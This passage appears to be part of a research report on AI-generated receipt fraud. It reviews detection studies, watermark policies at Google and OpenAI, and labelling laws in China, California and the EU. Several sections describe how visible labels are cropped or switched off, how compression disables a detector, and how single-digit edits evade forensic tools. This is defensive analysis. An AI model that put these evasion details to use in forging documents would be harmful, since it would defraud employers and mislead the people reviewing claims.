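Zhang and colleagues attribute the best models' lead to arithmetic. In their example, the items on a receipt add up to $24.74, but the printed subtotal is $24.99. The table below fills in that example with invented items and the 8.25% tax rate.

| Line | Printed | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Sandwich | $8.49 | $8.49 |
| Soup | $6.75 | $6.75 |
| Salad | $5.50 | $5.50 |
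| Coffee | $4.00 | $4.00 |
| Subtotal | $24.99 | $24.74 |
| Tax | $2.06 | $2.04 |
| Total | $27.05 | $26.78 |

The tax is correct for the printed subtotal, and the two add up to the printed total, so a manager who checks those three lines won't find the error unless she also adds up the items.

Claude flagged an incorrect sum in 97.2% of the generated receipts, and Gemini in 85.9%. These figures may overstate how often the generator got the sum wrong. Grok flagged 96.0%, but it also classified nearly every genuine receipt as generated, so it may have flagged incorrect sums in those too. The paper gives no comparable figure for the genuine receipts. Zhang and colleagues describe the reported errors as confirmed in one passage, but acknowledge in another that they have no independent check of the arithmetic.

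Arithmetic errors may also matter less than the researchers suggest. To imitate a forger who corrects the sums first, they discarded every detection that rested on arithmetic alone. Claude's F1 fell only from 0.975 to 0.918 and Gemini's from 0.890 to 0.840, because both had found other faults, such as receipts from "Anytown, USA". GPT-5 Nano depended more on the sums, and its F1 fell from 0.685 to 0.518.

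Items that don't add up to the total are good evidence of a careless fake. The mismatch can also expose an edited receipt, because an employee who changes only the total leaves items that still add up to the old amount. But a correct sum is only weak evidence that a receipt is real, because a forger can check it too.

### One changed number

In *AIForge-Doc*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied genuine documents with a single altered number. They used 4,061 receipts and forms from public collections, making about nine tenths of the edits with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and the rest with Ideogram v2 Edit. For each edit, their software cut out the area around a number, had the generator replace the number in matching type, and pasted only the new number back into the original. On one Indonesian receipt, "27,500.00" became "15,710.64". The altered patch covered a median of 0.9% of the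 picture, and an edit cost about one cent.

Unlike an edit in ChatGPT, this method always keeps the rest of the picture unchanged. It also leaves very little for a watermark check to find, because over 99% of the pixels in a typical forgery come from the original photo.

Wu and colleagues then ran three detectors on 812 forged and 812 genuine documents. TruFor is a general forgery detector that looks, among other things, for breaks in the noise pattern a camera leaves in a photo. DocTamper is a detector trained on documents altered with conventional editing. The researchers asked the third, GPT-4o, whether anyone had altered a number.

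Each detector gave every document a suspicion score, *s*. The researchers summarised these scores as an AUC, short for "area under the curve", which is the chance that a randomly chosen forgery gets a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine document, with ties counting as half:

$$\text{AUC}=P(s_{\text{forged}}>s_{\text{genuine}})+\tfrac{1}{2}\,P(s_{\text{forged}}=s_{\text{genuine}})$$

A detector that scored documents at random would rank the forgery higher in half of all pairs, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. At 0.6, it would rank about 60 out of 100 pairs correctly. When people see a forgery next to its original and pick one, the share of correct choices can be read the same way.

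A follow-up, *When the Forger Is the Judge* (2026), used OpenAI's newer GPT-Image-2 to alter 3,066 documents and added human participants. The table compares both studies' results with the scores that the developers of TruFor and DocTamper reported on older kinds of forgery.

| Judge | Older kinds of forgery | Gemini and Ideogram edits | GPT-Image-2 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruFor | 0.96 | 0.751 | 0.599 |
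| DocTamper | 0.98 | 0.563 | 0.585 |
| GPT-4o | – | 0.509 | – |
| GPT-Image-2 | – | – | 0.532 |
| People | – | – | 0.501 |

People did about as well as chance. TruFor's fall from 0.751 to 0.599 suggests that the newer generator leaves fewer of the traces TruFor detects. Its score also varied between generators in the first study, from 0.778 on Gemini's edits to 0.521 on Ideogram's, although only 85 test images came from Ideogram. The drop from its 0.96 on older forgeries is harder to interpret because that score comes from ordinary photographs, so some of the decline may be due to the switch to documents.

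ChannelNews' *AI Can Fake Receipts In Seconds But Can’t Detect Them, Researchers Warn* reports that GPT-Image-2 classified nearly 85% of its own fakes as genuine. More detailed instructions made its judgement worse, because it invented reasons. The article also reports that OpenAI's filters blocked only about 10% of the suspicious editing requests.

Many of the edits in the first study would not help someone pad an expense claim. In the largest group, 1,696 English receipts, the software mostly changed phone numbers and street addresses. In another 946 receipts, it often changed contact details or return terms, for example from seven days to five. Only the 1,000 Indonesian receipts mainly had altered prices. Checking the arithmetic can't expose a wrong phone number, but it should expose a price that doesn't fit the rest of the bill. A reviewer who does this might therefore do better on an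 inflated lunch receipt than the scores suggest.

### An independent test with 136 people

Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, tested photographs of the kind people submit in consumer disputes and insurance claims. They collected 200 genuine pictures in ten categories, from damaged cars to receipts, and had six generators imitate each one. The 136 participants had no forensic training. Each saw 10 genuine and 10 generated pictures and knew that some might be generated.

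When they gave a verdict, they were right 64.8% of the time, but their accuracy depended heavily on the generator. They recognised 93.0% of the pictures from Alibaba's Qwen-Image-Plus, 52.5% of those from OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5 and 48.5% of those from Google's Gemini-3-Pro-Image. This supports Scam AI's finding that people do no better than chance against strong generators, even with pictures generated from scratch.

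Tencent's Hunyuan-Image-3.0 was the only one of the six models that put a visible watermark on its images, in the lower right corner. The researchers covered the bottom 8% of each of its images, so participants judged only the rest. The study therefore can't show how much the watermark would have helped, but it does show that a watermark in a corner is easy to hide.

For receipts and lists, participants missed only 29.1% of the fakes, almost the lowest miss rate of any category. But they also called 51.3% of the genuine ones fake, the highest rate of false alarms. In their comments, they pointed to creases, warped paper and crooked text, all of which are normal on a receipt that has been in someone's pocket. One objected that a receipt was "not a clean rectangle". The 51.3% is based on 119 judgements, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 60%.

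Zhang's raters would have flagged only 12% of the genuine receipts. The two studies used different pictures, but the task probably matters too, since Zhang's raters were scoring appearance and Tan's participants were looking for fakes. A company that warns its managers about AI receipts may therefore catch more fakes but also make more false accusations. Taking longer doesn't seem to help. In Tan's study, the fastest fifth of answers, given after about 12 seconds, were right 72.0% of the time, compared with 60.6% for the slowest fifth, given after about two minutes. This is probably because people spend longest on the pictures they can't work out.

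Tan and colleagues also showed all the pictures to four language models. The models never labelled a genuine picture as generated, but on average they detected only 14.8% of the pictures from GPT-Image-1.5 and 5.9% of those from Gemini-3-Pro-Image. These rates are far below Claude's 97.2% in Zhang's study, but Zhang and colleagues had told their models to check sums, taxes and addresses. Tan and colleagues asked for a general judgement, and some of their pictures, such as those of cracked phones, had no sums to check. On receipts and lists, the best of Tan's models was right 90.0% of the time, compared with 60.8% for the people.

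### How detectors cope with newer generators

Tan and colleagues tried three specialised detectors as well. The best caught 9.2% of the 1,200 generated pictures, and one caught none.

*TextRich* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, Sichuan University, 2026) tested five detectors on 12,095 images full of text, such as posters, tables and receipts. About half were genuine, and GPT-Image-2 made the rest. Four of the detectors labelled nearly every image genuine and caught between 8% and 17% of the fakes. The fifth, NPR, caught 81%. It examines how neighbouring pixels relate to each other, because generators leave a pattern there when they enlarge an image internally.

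When the researchers saved the pictures as moderately compressed JPEG files, NPR caught almost none of the fakes in any of the six categories. An expense system that compresses uploads could therefore unintentionally disable such a detector. Even the 81% before compression may be too high, because the generated images were uncompressed PNG files and some of the genuine ones were JPEGs. NPR may partly have been distinguishing file types.

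A general language model, Qwen3.5-27B, caught 84.7% of the generated receipts and wrongly flagged 36 of 986 genuine ones, but it caught only 6.9% of the generated tables. All the genuine receipts came from the scanned collection for the 2019 ICDAR competition, so the model may have recognised the look of those scans, which would not help it judge a new photo.

Developers can build detectors for the new generators. *Venus-DeFakerOne* (2026) reports 95.77% accuracy for its own detector on pictures from GPT-Image-2, and explains that older detectors struggle because this generator leaves cleaner textures and fewer small faults. The detector's developers ran that test themselves, and the result is weak evidence of how the detector will do on the next generator.

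Finding the altered spot in a document is harder still. *Agentic Tool-Augmented Reasoning for Explainable Image Forgery Detection* (2026) measures how closely the area a tool marks matches the area that was changed, with 100% as a perfect match. Across two sets of altered text images, its own method averaged 36.5%, TruFor 23.4% and GPT-5.4 7.3%. On the set made from scanned receipts, TruFor scored 6.1% and GPT-5.4 2.7%. Employers therefore mostly can't rely on software to show them which digit was forged. Researchers have begun to study documents as a separate problem. *Beyond Natural Images* (2026), for instance, introduces AIGDoc, a benchmark for detecting generated document images.

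### What experienced loan reviewers reported

Lay people judging single pictures are a poor stand-in for professionals reviewing a whole file. Ren, Shen and colleagues (2026) came closer to professional review in *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?* They used 47 genuine PDFs issued to one person, including bank statements, pay stubs and tax forms. AI coding agents used a PDF editor to replace that person's name, address and identifying numbers with those of three fictitious applicants. All the amounts and dates, and the banks' own fonts and layouts, stayed the same. Because these were edited PDFs, not generated images, the study did not test the visual faults of image generators.

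Three freelancers who had worked as underwriters or loan processors each reviewed one applicant's documents. They knew the work was for research, but not that anyone had altered the files. They returned 132 judgements, 115 of which were "Clear". A comparison with the original documents showed that 14 judgements (10.6%) included a concern that matched a real edit.

All 14 concerns that matched an edit were about identifying numbers that disagreed. The editing had introduced these mismatches by accident, and the researchers knowingly left them in. Reviewers reported the mismatch in 9 of 23 judgements when a single file contradicted itself, for example with two different endings for the same account number, and in 5 of 78 when they could find it only by comparing files. In the 31 judgements on files without a known mismatch, no concern matched an edit.

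Reviewers' comments about appearance did not distinguish fake statements from genuine ones either. Reviewers wrote that some transactions looked cropped and some backgrounds looked inconsistent, but the genuine statements looked the same. They also questioned a zero balance on an account that really was empty. People in Tan's study had also mistaken ordinary features of real receipts for signs of forgery.

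The study is too small to give a detection rate for the profession. Each reviewer saw a different set of documents, and one later changed 18 verdicts from "Suspicious" to "Clear", saying they were mislabelled. The job paid $25 or $30 and was advertised as taking up to three hours, which leaves at most about four minutes per file. Most importantly, every file was forged, so nobody knows how many genuine documents the reviewers would have questioned.

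The difference between 9 of 23 and 5 of 78 is still informative for expense claims. Checking a receipt against a card statement, or against another employee's receipt from the same restaurant, requires comparing files, and these reviewers rarely found a mismatch that way. Software can make these comparisons for every claim if the employer has the other record.

### A reviewer without an explicit signal

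The table shows what these rates would mean in an expense department by applying each study's results to the earlier example of 1,000 receipts, 10 of them AI-generated.

| Reviewer | Fakes caught, of 10 | Genuine receipts flagged, of 990 | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Zhang and colleagues) | 8.1 | 23 | 26% |
| Qwen3.5-27B (Wang and colleagues) | 8.5 | 36 | 19% |
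| Claude Sonnet 4 (Zhang and colleagues) | 9.7 | 69 | 12% |
| People rating appearance (Zhang and colleagues) | 7.7 | 119 | 6% |
| People looking for fakes (Tan and colleagues) | 7.1 | 508 | 1% |

Even with the best of these, about three out of four flagged receipts would be genuine, so a flag justifies asking for a card statement but not accusing an employee. The table also overstates how many fakes would be caught, because Zhang's fakes came from an older generator and Tan's figure includes pictures from two generators that people recognised easily. None of these rates covers genuine receipts with one changed figure, on which people scored 0.501.

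A manager who approves lunch claims between meetings spends a few seconds on each receipt, with no warning that a particular one might be fake. She would probably flag far fewer genuine receipts than Tan's participants did, but miss more of the fakes. Vinogradov found that image generators imitate the look of identity documents but not their forensic authenticity. An expert would have little to add on an ordinary restaurant receipt, however, because it has no official security features to examine.

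An expense reviewer can reasonably expect to catch contradictions, such as items that don't add up, a price the restaurant doesn't charge, or a dinner in a city the employee never visited. These checks work on careless fakes however realistic the picture looks, and software can do the arithmetic. If the forger has made the contents consistent, studying the picture longer is unlikely to help, and the reviewer would have to ask the restaurant or the bank.

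## Visible labels on generated images, and the laws that ask for them

A manager who has only a picture of a receipt must judge from its creases and sums whether it was AI-generated. A visible label would show that it was, if the label is still on the picture when the manager receives it. Google put a visible label on every image from its Gemini app in 2025, then let users turn it off a year later. OpenAI put one on its videos, but ChatGPT's images have one only if the user asks for it. China, California and the EU all have labelling rules, but only China's would normally require a visible label on a generated receipt.

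### Google's logo and the switch that turns it off

Google's *Upload and edit your images directly in the Gemini app* mentions an experiment with a visible watermark on all images from Gemini, the company's chat assistant. By 26 August 2025, every image the app made or edited got a visible watermark in addition to the invisible SynthID, according to *Image editing in Gemini just got a major upgrade* (Sharon and Brichtova, 2025). Including edited images matters for expense claims, because a genuine restaurant receipt would also get the label if someone had Gemini change the date.

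The rule had exceptions within three months. When Google released Nano Banana Pro in November, it kept the visible label, a small logo known as the Gemini sparkle, for free users and Google AI Pro subscribers. Google's *Introducing Nano Banana Pro* exempts subscribers to the more expensive AI Ultra plan and users of Google AI Studio, a tool for developers, on the grounds that professionals need "a clean visual canvas". The post doesn't mention the label for subscribers to a third plan, AI Plus, or for companies that build the model into their own products. Chadha's fake PAN card had the logo, so he evidently made it with an account or tool that wasn't exempt.

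This arrangement comes close to the restricted exception that film studios and fraud trainers would need, but Google limited access by subscription and tool and didn't check what the image was for. Nobody would buy an expensive subscription just to fake a receipt for one $32 lunch, but someone who already had it for work could fake as many receipts as he liked.

On 14 August 2026, Google dropped the restriction. Thurrott's *Google Gemini Users Can Now Hide Watermarks on Their AI-Generated Media* (2026) describes a new setting that hides the visible label on images, videos and music. The setting is coming first to Gemini and the film-making tool Flow, with the Search app to follow. Josh Woodward, the Google vice president who announced it, said it is available everywhere except in countries where the law requires visible labels. TechRadar's *Gemini now lets you turn off the visible watermark*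 (2026) names China as one of those countries.

Woodward called the change a "papercut fixed", meaning that it removed a small annoyance. He also told users that Google was balancing creative control and safety, since SynthID and C2PA metadata remain in the file. OpenAI made a similar argument in April 2025, but Google has a better hidden signal to support it. Anyone can ask Gemini or Google Search whether Google's tools made an image, but a manager has to suspect the image before thinking to check.

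The label stays unless the user turns it off (Android Authority, 2026). People often leave settings alone, and an employee making her first fake receipt in a hurry may not know this one exists. But she would see the logo on the finished picture and have an obvious reason to look for a way to hide it.

The logo also has no words, so it works as a warning only for people who recognize it. An accountant who has never used Gemini might mistake the small star in the corner of a generated receipt for part of the restaurant's design or a mark left by a scanning app.

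### The label that ChatGPT's images never kept

OpenAI seems to have considered something similar during the receipt controversy. Business Today's *Watermarks on the way* (2025) reported on 10 April that the researcher Tibor Blaho had found the phrase "image-gen-watermark-for-free" in a test version of ChatGPT's Android app. The name suggests a label for users who don't pay. OpenAI had not announced one.

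The app's version number was 1.2025.091. The last part appears to be the day of the year, which would mean OpenAI built that version on 1 April, three days after Das posted his steakhouse receipt. That is fast for a response to criticism, so the company may have planned the label before the launch, perhaps as an advertisement or a reason to subscribe.

Work on it continued for a while. Android Authority found code for a "Save without watermark" option in test version 1.2025.196, which by the same reckoning dates from mid-July. The site warned that features found this way may never be released.

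There is no good evidence that this one did. In August 2026, TechRadar wrote that Gemini's new setting put it on a par with ChatGPT, "which doesn't have visible watermarks on images". OpenAI's May 2026 post on provenance lists the company's earlier experience with watermarks, and the only visible ones it mentions are those on videos from Sora, its video generator. OpenAI may have run a limited trial among some free users, but it would probably have mentioned a label that had appeared on millions of ChatGPT images.

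ChatGPT can still add a visible label on request. OpenAI's help page suggests the wording "Include a visible OpenAI watermark in the image" and says this works in ChatGPT, Codex and the API. The model draws the label as part of the picture, and the page doesn't specify its size or position. Two users who type the same sentence may get different labels, which makes it hard for expense software to look for one. According to the page, the label is also separate from the C2PA and SynthID signals, so an image could have both signals but no visible label.

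### Sora's moving watermark

OpenAI treated video very differently. When it released the Sora 2 video generator on 30 September 2025, it promised in *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025) that "all outputs carry a visible watermark" at launch. According to OpenAI's system card for Sora 2, the watermark moved on videos downloaded from the Sora website or app. A moving label is harder to crop out, but a still picture of a receipt can't have one.

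On 7 October, a week after Sora 2 launched, 404 Media's *Sora 2 Watermark Removers Flood the Web* reported that half a dozen websites offered to remove its watermark within minutes. The reporters tried three, and all three worked. How quickly these sites appeared suggests considerable demand for unmarked videos, but it is weaker evidence about fake lunch receipts. Someone who wants a video to go viral has more reason to look for such a site than someone claiming $32 for lunch. A video shared online also reaches many more people who might notice traces of the removal.

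OpenAI also let subscribers to its $200-a-month Pro plan download videos without the label, according to *OpenAI does not appear to be applying watermarks honestly*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The post also disputes OpenAI's statement that every Sora video had C2PA metadata. By March 2026, OpenAI had weakened its promise about visible watermarks, saying in *Creating with Sora safely* (2026) that "many" outputs carry one. It closed Sora on 26 April 2026.

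The table compares what each product did by default.

| Product | Visible label by default | How a user could get an image or video without one |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini app, August 2025 | Yes | No exception announced |
| Nano Banana Pro, November 2025 | Yes, for free and AI Pro users | Subscribe to AI Ultra or use AI Studio |
| Gemini app, since August 2026 | Yes | Turn the label off in the settings, where the law allows |
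| Sora 2, 2025 to 2026 | Yes | Subscribe to the Pro plan |
| ChatGPT images, August 2026 | No | Do nothing |

Google and OpenAI each launched a new product that labeled everything it generated, then made exceptions for paying customers. This suggests that customers dislike the labels, and a company that adds them by choice risks losing those customers to one that doesn't. Labels aren't necessarily commercially impossible, though, since Gemini still adds one by default.

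### What generators do with a request for a receipt

A generator could also refuse to make the receipt, or write SAMPLE across it by default. But researchers and reporters had little trouble getting fake receipts and identity documents out of OpenAI's image models in 2026.

ChatGPT wrote "sample" or "demo" on some of the passports it made in April 2025. There seems to be no published count of how often any current generator does this on receipts. Pictures posted online can't show the rate, because people rarely post results that disappointed them. Researchers could measure it by sending the same plain request to each generator many times and counting the refusals, the labelled receipts and the unlabelled ones.

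The system card for ChatGPT Images 2.5 doesn't contain such a test, but it does report how the safeguards responded when OpenAI gave the main model prompts designed to produce images that break its policies. In 77.0% of cases, the system produced an image that the automated grader considered safe. It blocked an unsafe image in 21.9% and would have shown one in the remaining 1.09%.

These proportions vary greatly by subject. The system blocked 89.1% of attempts to generate sexual content. In the broad category of violent and nonviolent wrongdoing, which presumably includes fraud, it blocked only 10.2%, and 86.9% ended in an image graded as safe. This may mean that the model often answered harmful requests with harmless images, as when it gave Axios a generic identity card instead of a New Jersey licence. It may also mean that the grader passed images whose harm depends on their later use,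 such as a fake lunch receipt.

As in 2025, a reasoning model checks the finished image before the user sees it. A model that can judge whether an image is too violent could probably also recognize a receipt. According to the card, the model can only show the image or withhold it. Adding a visible label would be a third option, and it would suit documents better than the other two because most people who ask for a mock receipt aren't planning fraud.

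### One receipt under three laws

Suppose again that an employee generates a receipt for a $62 lunch at a real restaurant, downloads it and attaches it to an expense claim. The table shows what each law would require of her and the company that runs the generator if it applied to them.

| Law | Hidden mark in the file | Visible label when the receipt reaches the employer |
|---|---|---|
| China's labelling measures | Required | Yes, unless she obtained an unlabelled file or someone removed the label |
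| California's AI Transparency Act | Required from large providers | Only if she chose to include one |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Required | Only if she disclosed the forgery herself |

False expense claims are illegal in all three places, whether or not the image is labelled. The labelling laws matter because they also apply to the company that makes the image, which has no reason to deceive the employer.

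### China

China's *Measures for Labeling AI-Generated Synthetic Content* took effect on 1 September 2025. They distinguish "explicit" labels, which people can see or hear, from "implicit" labels in the file's data. Article 4 requires companies to put a conspicuous explicit label in a suitable place on images from services that could confuse or mislead the public. If a service lets users download, copy or export its output, the exported file must contain the label, so a notice beside the image on the website isn't enough. Because of this provision, the label can still be on a fake receipt when someone submits it with an expense claim.

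A mandatory national standard, GB 45438-2025, specifies the details. On an image, the label must be legible text at an edge or in a corner. It must mention AI and state that the content is generated or synthetic. The height of the characters must be at least 5% of the image's shorter side.

For a portrait image of 1,024 by 1,536 pixels, the minimum is about 51 pixels:

$$0.05\times 1024 = 51.2$$

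If the receipt's 40 lines of print filled the whole picture, each line would have about 38 pixels of height, so the label would be larger than the restaurant's ordinary type. But a short Chinese label meaning "AI-generated" is roughly three times as wide as it is high, so it would cover only about 0.5% of the picture. It would fit easily within the bottom 8% that Tan and colleagues covered to hide the watermark on Tencent's images.

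Ordinary text-recognition software can read the label, because it is text, but not Google's sparkle. The software would still have to check for the label, since a system that extracts only the merchant, the date and the total might read it and discard it with the rest of the page.

As an exception, Article 9 lets a company provide a file without the explicit label if the user asks for it and the user agreement makes clear that the user is then responsible for labelling. The implicit label stays in the metadata. For at least six months, the company must keep a record of who received the file.

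This exception is more careful than a switch in a settings menu, because the user gives up some anonymity to get an image without a visible label. Being on record might make a person planning a false claim hesitate, and a film studio loses nothing by it. But a typical fraud in the ACFE's data goes undiscovered for a year, and by then a company that keeps records for only the minimum period could have deleted those for the first fakes.

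Article 10 forbids maliciously deleting, altering, forging or hiding the labels, or offering tools for doing so. It also requires users to declare generated content when they publish it on an online platform. Social media and similar services must check uploads for implicit labels and add their own notice. An employer's private expense system isn't such a service, so nobody would put the label back on a receipt that had lost it.

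Chinese employers also depend less on pictures of receipts. They usually need a *fapiao*, an official invoice issued through the tax authority's system, and can look up its number in the authority's records. A generated restaurant bill was therefore already less useful to a forger in China, the country with the strictest labelling law.

### California

California's AI Transparency Act (SB 942) was due to take effect on 1 January 2026, but a second law, AB 853, delayed it to 2 August 2026. The Act covers companies whose generators are publicly accessible in California and have more than a million monthly users. This includes OpenAI and Google but excludes many small image apps.

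These companies must put a "latent", or hidden, disclosure in the images their systems create. As far as is technically feasible and reasonable, it must give the company's name, the system's name and version, the time and date, and a unique identifier, either directly or through a link. It should also be extremely difficult to remove. The date could help expose the lunch receipt, as it could in a C2PA manifest.

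The company must offer users the option of including a visible label, which the Act calls a "manifest" disclosure. The label must identify the image as AI-generated in a way that is clear, conspicuous and understandable to a reasonable person, and it must be as hard to remove as is feasible. A teacher preparing a worksheet might include one, but the employee with the false claim would not. Her $62 receipt would reach the employer without a visible label, and the company would have complied fully with the Act.

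The existing options may not meet this standard. OpenAI's users can ask for a label in a prompt, but the result depends on what the model draws, and a flat line of text in a corner is not extremely difficult to remove. Google's sparkle is consistent but contains no words, so a court might doubt that a reasonable person would understand it. Even a label that met the standard would not help the employer, because the user could choose not to add it.

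The detection tool the Act requires is more useful to her. Each covered company must let people check for free whether its system created or altered an image, and must support checks through an API. OpenAI added API access to its verification service on 31 July 2026, two days before the Act's start date, though its announcement doesn't mention California. The Act allows reasonable limits on access where there is a demonstrable risk to the security or integrity of the generator. It is unclear whether that covers OpenAI's refusal to give commercial fraud prevention higher limits, since an expense firm could still use the free default allowance.

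AB 853 also prohibits large social media, file-sharing and mass-messaging platforms and search engines from knowingly stripping standard provenance data from users' uploads from 2027, to the extent technically feasible. X's removal of metadata from thousands of generated pictures would then be hard to defend. The rule doesn't cover an employer's expense system that compresses an upload and loses the manifest. From 2028, makers of new phones and cameras for sale in California must embed a hidden disclosure in photos by default. Genuine photos of receipts would gradually come to carry this disclosure, so its absence would be a little more informative than it is now.

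The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. Breaking the law for a year would therefore cost about $1.8 million, which is unlikely to deter the largest companies.

### The European Union

Article 50 of the EU AI Act divides responsibility between two parties. Paragraph 2 covers the provider, meaning the company that develops the generator, or has it developed, and offers it under its own name. The provider must ensure that the output is marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificial, but the marking doesn't have to be visible to people. It must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible. The duty applies regardless of the number of users, and free and open-source systems aren't exempt.

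It exempts systems that only assist with standard editing, or that don't substantially change the user's material or its meaning. This is a sensible distinction for receipts. Straightening a crooked photo doesn't change the receipt's meaning, but changing $62 to $92 changes the amount the receipt is supposed to prove, even if it alters only a few pixels, so the exemption shouldn't apply.

Paragraph 4 requires "deployers", the Act's term for those who use the system, to disclose that a deepfake they create is artificial. The Act defines a deepfake as generated or manipulated image, audio or video content that resembles existing persons, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic. A convincing fake bill from a real restaurant appears to fit this definition, but one from a plausible invented restaurant may not, even though it would deceive an accountant just as well.

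Even for the real restaurant, the duty might not apply to the employee. The Act excludes people who use AI in a personal, non-professional activity. Filing expenses is part of her job, but she did it to keep $62 for herself and may have made the receipt at home on her own account. If the duty does apply, she must clearly tell the manager that the picture is AI-generated, no later than when the manager first sees it. A sentence in the claim's comment field might be enough, so the image itself might not need a label.

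An honest employee who lost a taxi receipt could easily comply with a disclosure rule by attaching a generated replacement and writing that it is one. The employer could then decide whether to accept it. An employee who invented a lunch could comply only by admitting in the claim that the receipt was fake.

The Act has a lighter rule for evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional works, where the disclosure must not spoil the audience's enjoyment. A film could therefore show a generated receipt in close-up and disclose it in the credits. The best objection to compulsory labels is that some honest uses need realism, and this rule allows for those uses without giving every user an unmarked file by default. It can do so because it applies to how someone presents the image, which the company running the generator can't know when it creates the file.

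Article 50 started to apply on 2 August 2026. Providers whose systems were already on the market by that date have until 2 December 2026 to add the machine-readable marking, under a July 2026 amendment that is part of the Digital Omnibus package. The amendment did not extend the deadline for disclosing deepfakes. ChatGPT Images 2.5 came out in September, so the extension doesn't cover it if it counts as a new system. OpenAI had already been adding both C2PA and SynthID since May.

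A voluntary code of practice translates the Article into technical measures. The European Commission considered no single technique sufficient, so its first draft, from December 2025, combined signed metadata with an invisible watermark. OpenAI now uses the same pair. The draft also proposed a common icon for deepfakes that people across the EU would learn to recognize. Such an icon would avoid the problem with Google's sparkle, but the deployer would have to apply it.

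OpenAI's help page cites "our commitments" under the code as a reason for extending provenance signals to text, and on 5 October 2026 the company announced that it was doing so in the EU to comply with the Act. Google began letting users hide its visible logo 12 days after Article 50 took effect, which was consistent with the law because it requires providers to add only marks that software can read.

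A company that breaches Article 50 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A provider could face that fine for leaving the hidden mark off the $62 receipt, but not for leaving off a visible one.

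## What visible markers would have changed

ChatGPT's receipts had no visible marker in 2025, so there is no direct evidence of how one would have affected expense fraud. We can still estimate the effect from the experience of central banks, passport offices and film studios, which have marked convincing copies for many years. Some of their markers failed in ways that matter for receipts.

### How others mark convincing copies

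The European Central Bank has one of the strictest rules. Under the ECB's *Images and reproduction rules*, a digital picture of a euro note must have the word "specimen" on it. The word's length must be at least 75% of the picture's length, and its height at least 15% of the picture's width. The ECB's FAQ adds that the word must run diagonally across the whole image in bold, opaque letters. The resolution can't exceed 72 dots per inch at the note's original size, so a print would look coarse even if someone removed the word.

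The United States relies on size to distinguish illustrations of dollar notes from real ones. According to the Bureau of Engraving and Printing's *Currency Image Use*, a colour illustration must be less than three quarters or more than one and a half times the real note's length and width. It must also be one-sided, and whoever makes it must destroy the files and plates after their final use. The size rule works because people know how big a banknote is. A photo of a receipt has no fixed size, so changing its size wouldn't show that the receipt is fake.

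A film prop has to look real in a close-up. HM Passport Office's *Specimen passports* (2023) explains how the UK government supplies prop passports. Staff check that the production company is legitimate, print a passport in a fictitious name and revoke it in the office's records. They stamp "Cancelled" only on visa pages that the film doesn't need. The company must keep the passport number and the machine-readable zone off screen, if necessary by having an actor cover them with a finger, and return the passport for destruction. The page that the audience sees may have no marker, because the protection comes mainly from the record and from control over who gets the prop. Restaurants have no shared register for cancelling prop receipts, so an AI company could copy only the control over who gets the prop.

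Some conventions use details that look ordinary but belong to nobody. Eastlake and Panitz (1999), in *Reserved Top Level DNS Names*, set aside web addresses ending in .test, .example, .invalid and .localhost, as well as example.com and two similar addresses. They worried that test software might get out of a closed network and contact a real address. A mock receipt made for a classroom can likewise end up outside it. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, lists 20 ranges of 1,000 telephone numbers for television and radio drama, such as 020 7946 0000 to 0999 for London. It doesn't give them to real customers, who might otherwise get calls from viewers. Software with Ofcom's list could recognize such a number as fictional, though few people would.

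### Logos, words and fictional details on a receipt

The table compares several of these ideas that an image generator could apply to receipts. The column on text-recognition software is a judgement based on how such software works, because no published test seems to cover marked receipts.

| Marker | Who would notice it | Would text-recognition software read it? | What a forger must redo |
|---|---|---|---|
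| Logo in a corner | Someone who looks there and knows the logo | Not if it has no words | One corner, by cropping or covering it |
| SPECIMEN over the total only | Anyone who checks the amount | Probably, or it would fail to read the total | One line |
| SPECIMEN diagonally across the receipt and its total | Anyone who opens the picture | Perhaps not, but it would misread many lines | Most of the receipt |
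| Openly fictional merchant | Anyone who reads the name | Yes, as the merchant's name | The name, wherever it appears |
| Impossible date, such as 30 February | A careful reader | Yes, but it might change the date to 2 March | One field |
| Reserved telephone number or web address | Almost nobody | Yes, if it has a list of them | One line |

The diagonal word is the hardest to remove. On a picture of 1,024 by 1,536 pixels, a word with the ECB's proportions would be about 1,152 pixels long and 154 pixels high, three times the minimum height of a Chinese label. If the receipt had 40 lines and filled the picture, the word would cross about 27 of them. Another image model might remove it in one request, but some of the text underneath would be guesswork, and the prices would still have to add up to the total.

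A marker word should run across the whole receipt, including the total. A word over the total alone covers the most important number but is much weaker, because the forger already knows what the total should be and can paste a new one over the word. The AIForge-Doc studies showed that such an edit is easy to make and hard to see.

A fictional merchant name, such as "Imaginary Diner", leaves a receipt readable, so a teacher can still use it. Expense software already extracts the merchant's name, so it could automatically reject the claim if that name were on an agreed list. But the name is easy to change, and readers won't recognize a receipt as fake if the invented name sounds ordinary, like "Decoder Bar".

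Using several fictional details at once would help. A receipt could include a reserved merchant name, a fictional street, a telephone number reserved for drama and a web address ending in .example. Software with a list of these details would still catch a forger who corrected the name but overlooked the telephone number. *IConMark* (2025) similarly watermarks general pictures by adding recognizable concepts to the scene, which are then counted by a model that can interpret images. It compared 1,080 marked pictures with 1,080 unmarked ones, but these weren't documents.

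### Marked banknotes that people accepted as money

Prop money shows that people can pass fakes as real even when they carry a visible label. Prop makers print "Motion Picture Use Only" or "Copy" on the notes, according to the San Francisco Fed's *U.S. Currency's Starring Role in Film*. The article also cites a Secret Service estimate that people have passed more than $2 million of prop money into circulation since the early 2000s. Extras and bystanders often carry the notes away from film sets.

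The Bundesbank's *Loss arising from counterfeits falls significantly* reports 67,963 counterfeit euro notes in German payments in 2025. A large proportion were easy to recognize, and some had "MovieMoney" or "Prop copy" printed on them. These simple fakes used to be mainly €10 and €20 notes, but more of them are now €50 notes. The bank's *Fewer counterfeits in circulation* reports about 30,000 counterfeits in the first half of 2026, with a slightly higher share of simple ones. Some now have the word "facsimile" or "Geçersiz", Turkish for "invalid".

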